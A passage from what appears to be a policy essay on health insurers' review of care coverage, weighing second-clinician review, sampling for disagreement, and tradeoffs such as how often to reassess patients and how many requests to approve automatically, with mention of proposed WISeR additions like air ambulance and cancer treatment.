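Inconsistency between reviewers is harder to fix. If two clinicians must agree before coverage ends, a patient's outcome depends less on who reads her file, but the insurer needs more clinicians and each denial takes longer. If a second clinician reviews only a random sample of files, the insurer can still learn how often reviewers disagree and decide whether a second opinion on every denial is worth paying for.

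None of these objections justifies predicting recorded stays when the decision depends on need, paying reviewers more for denials, or sending patients letters without usable reasons. Insurers will have to compromise on how often to reassess patients, how many requests to approve automatically and how many decisions to check. The right compromise depends on the kind of care. A 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists air ambulance transport and cancer treatment as possible additions to WISeR, and for those, a wait of several days could be far worse than an unnecessary approval.
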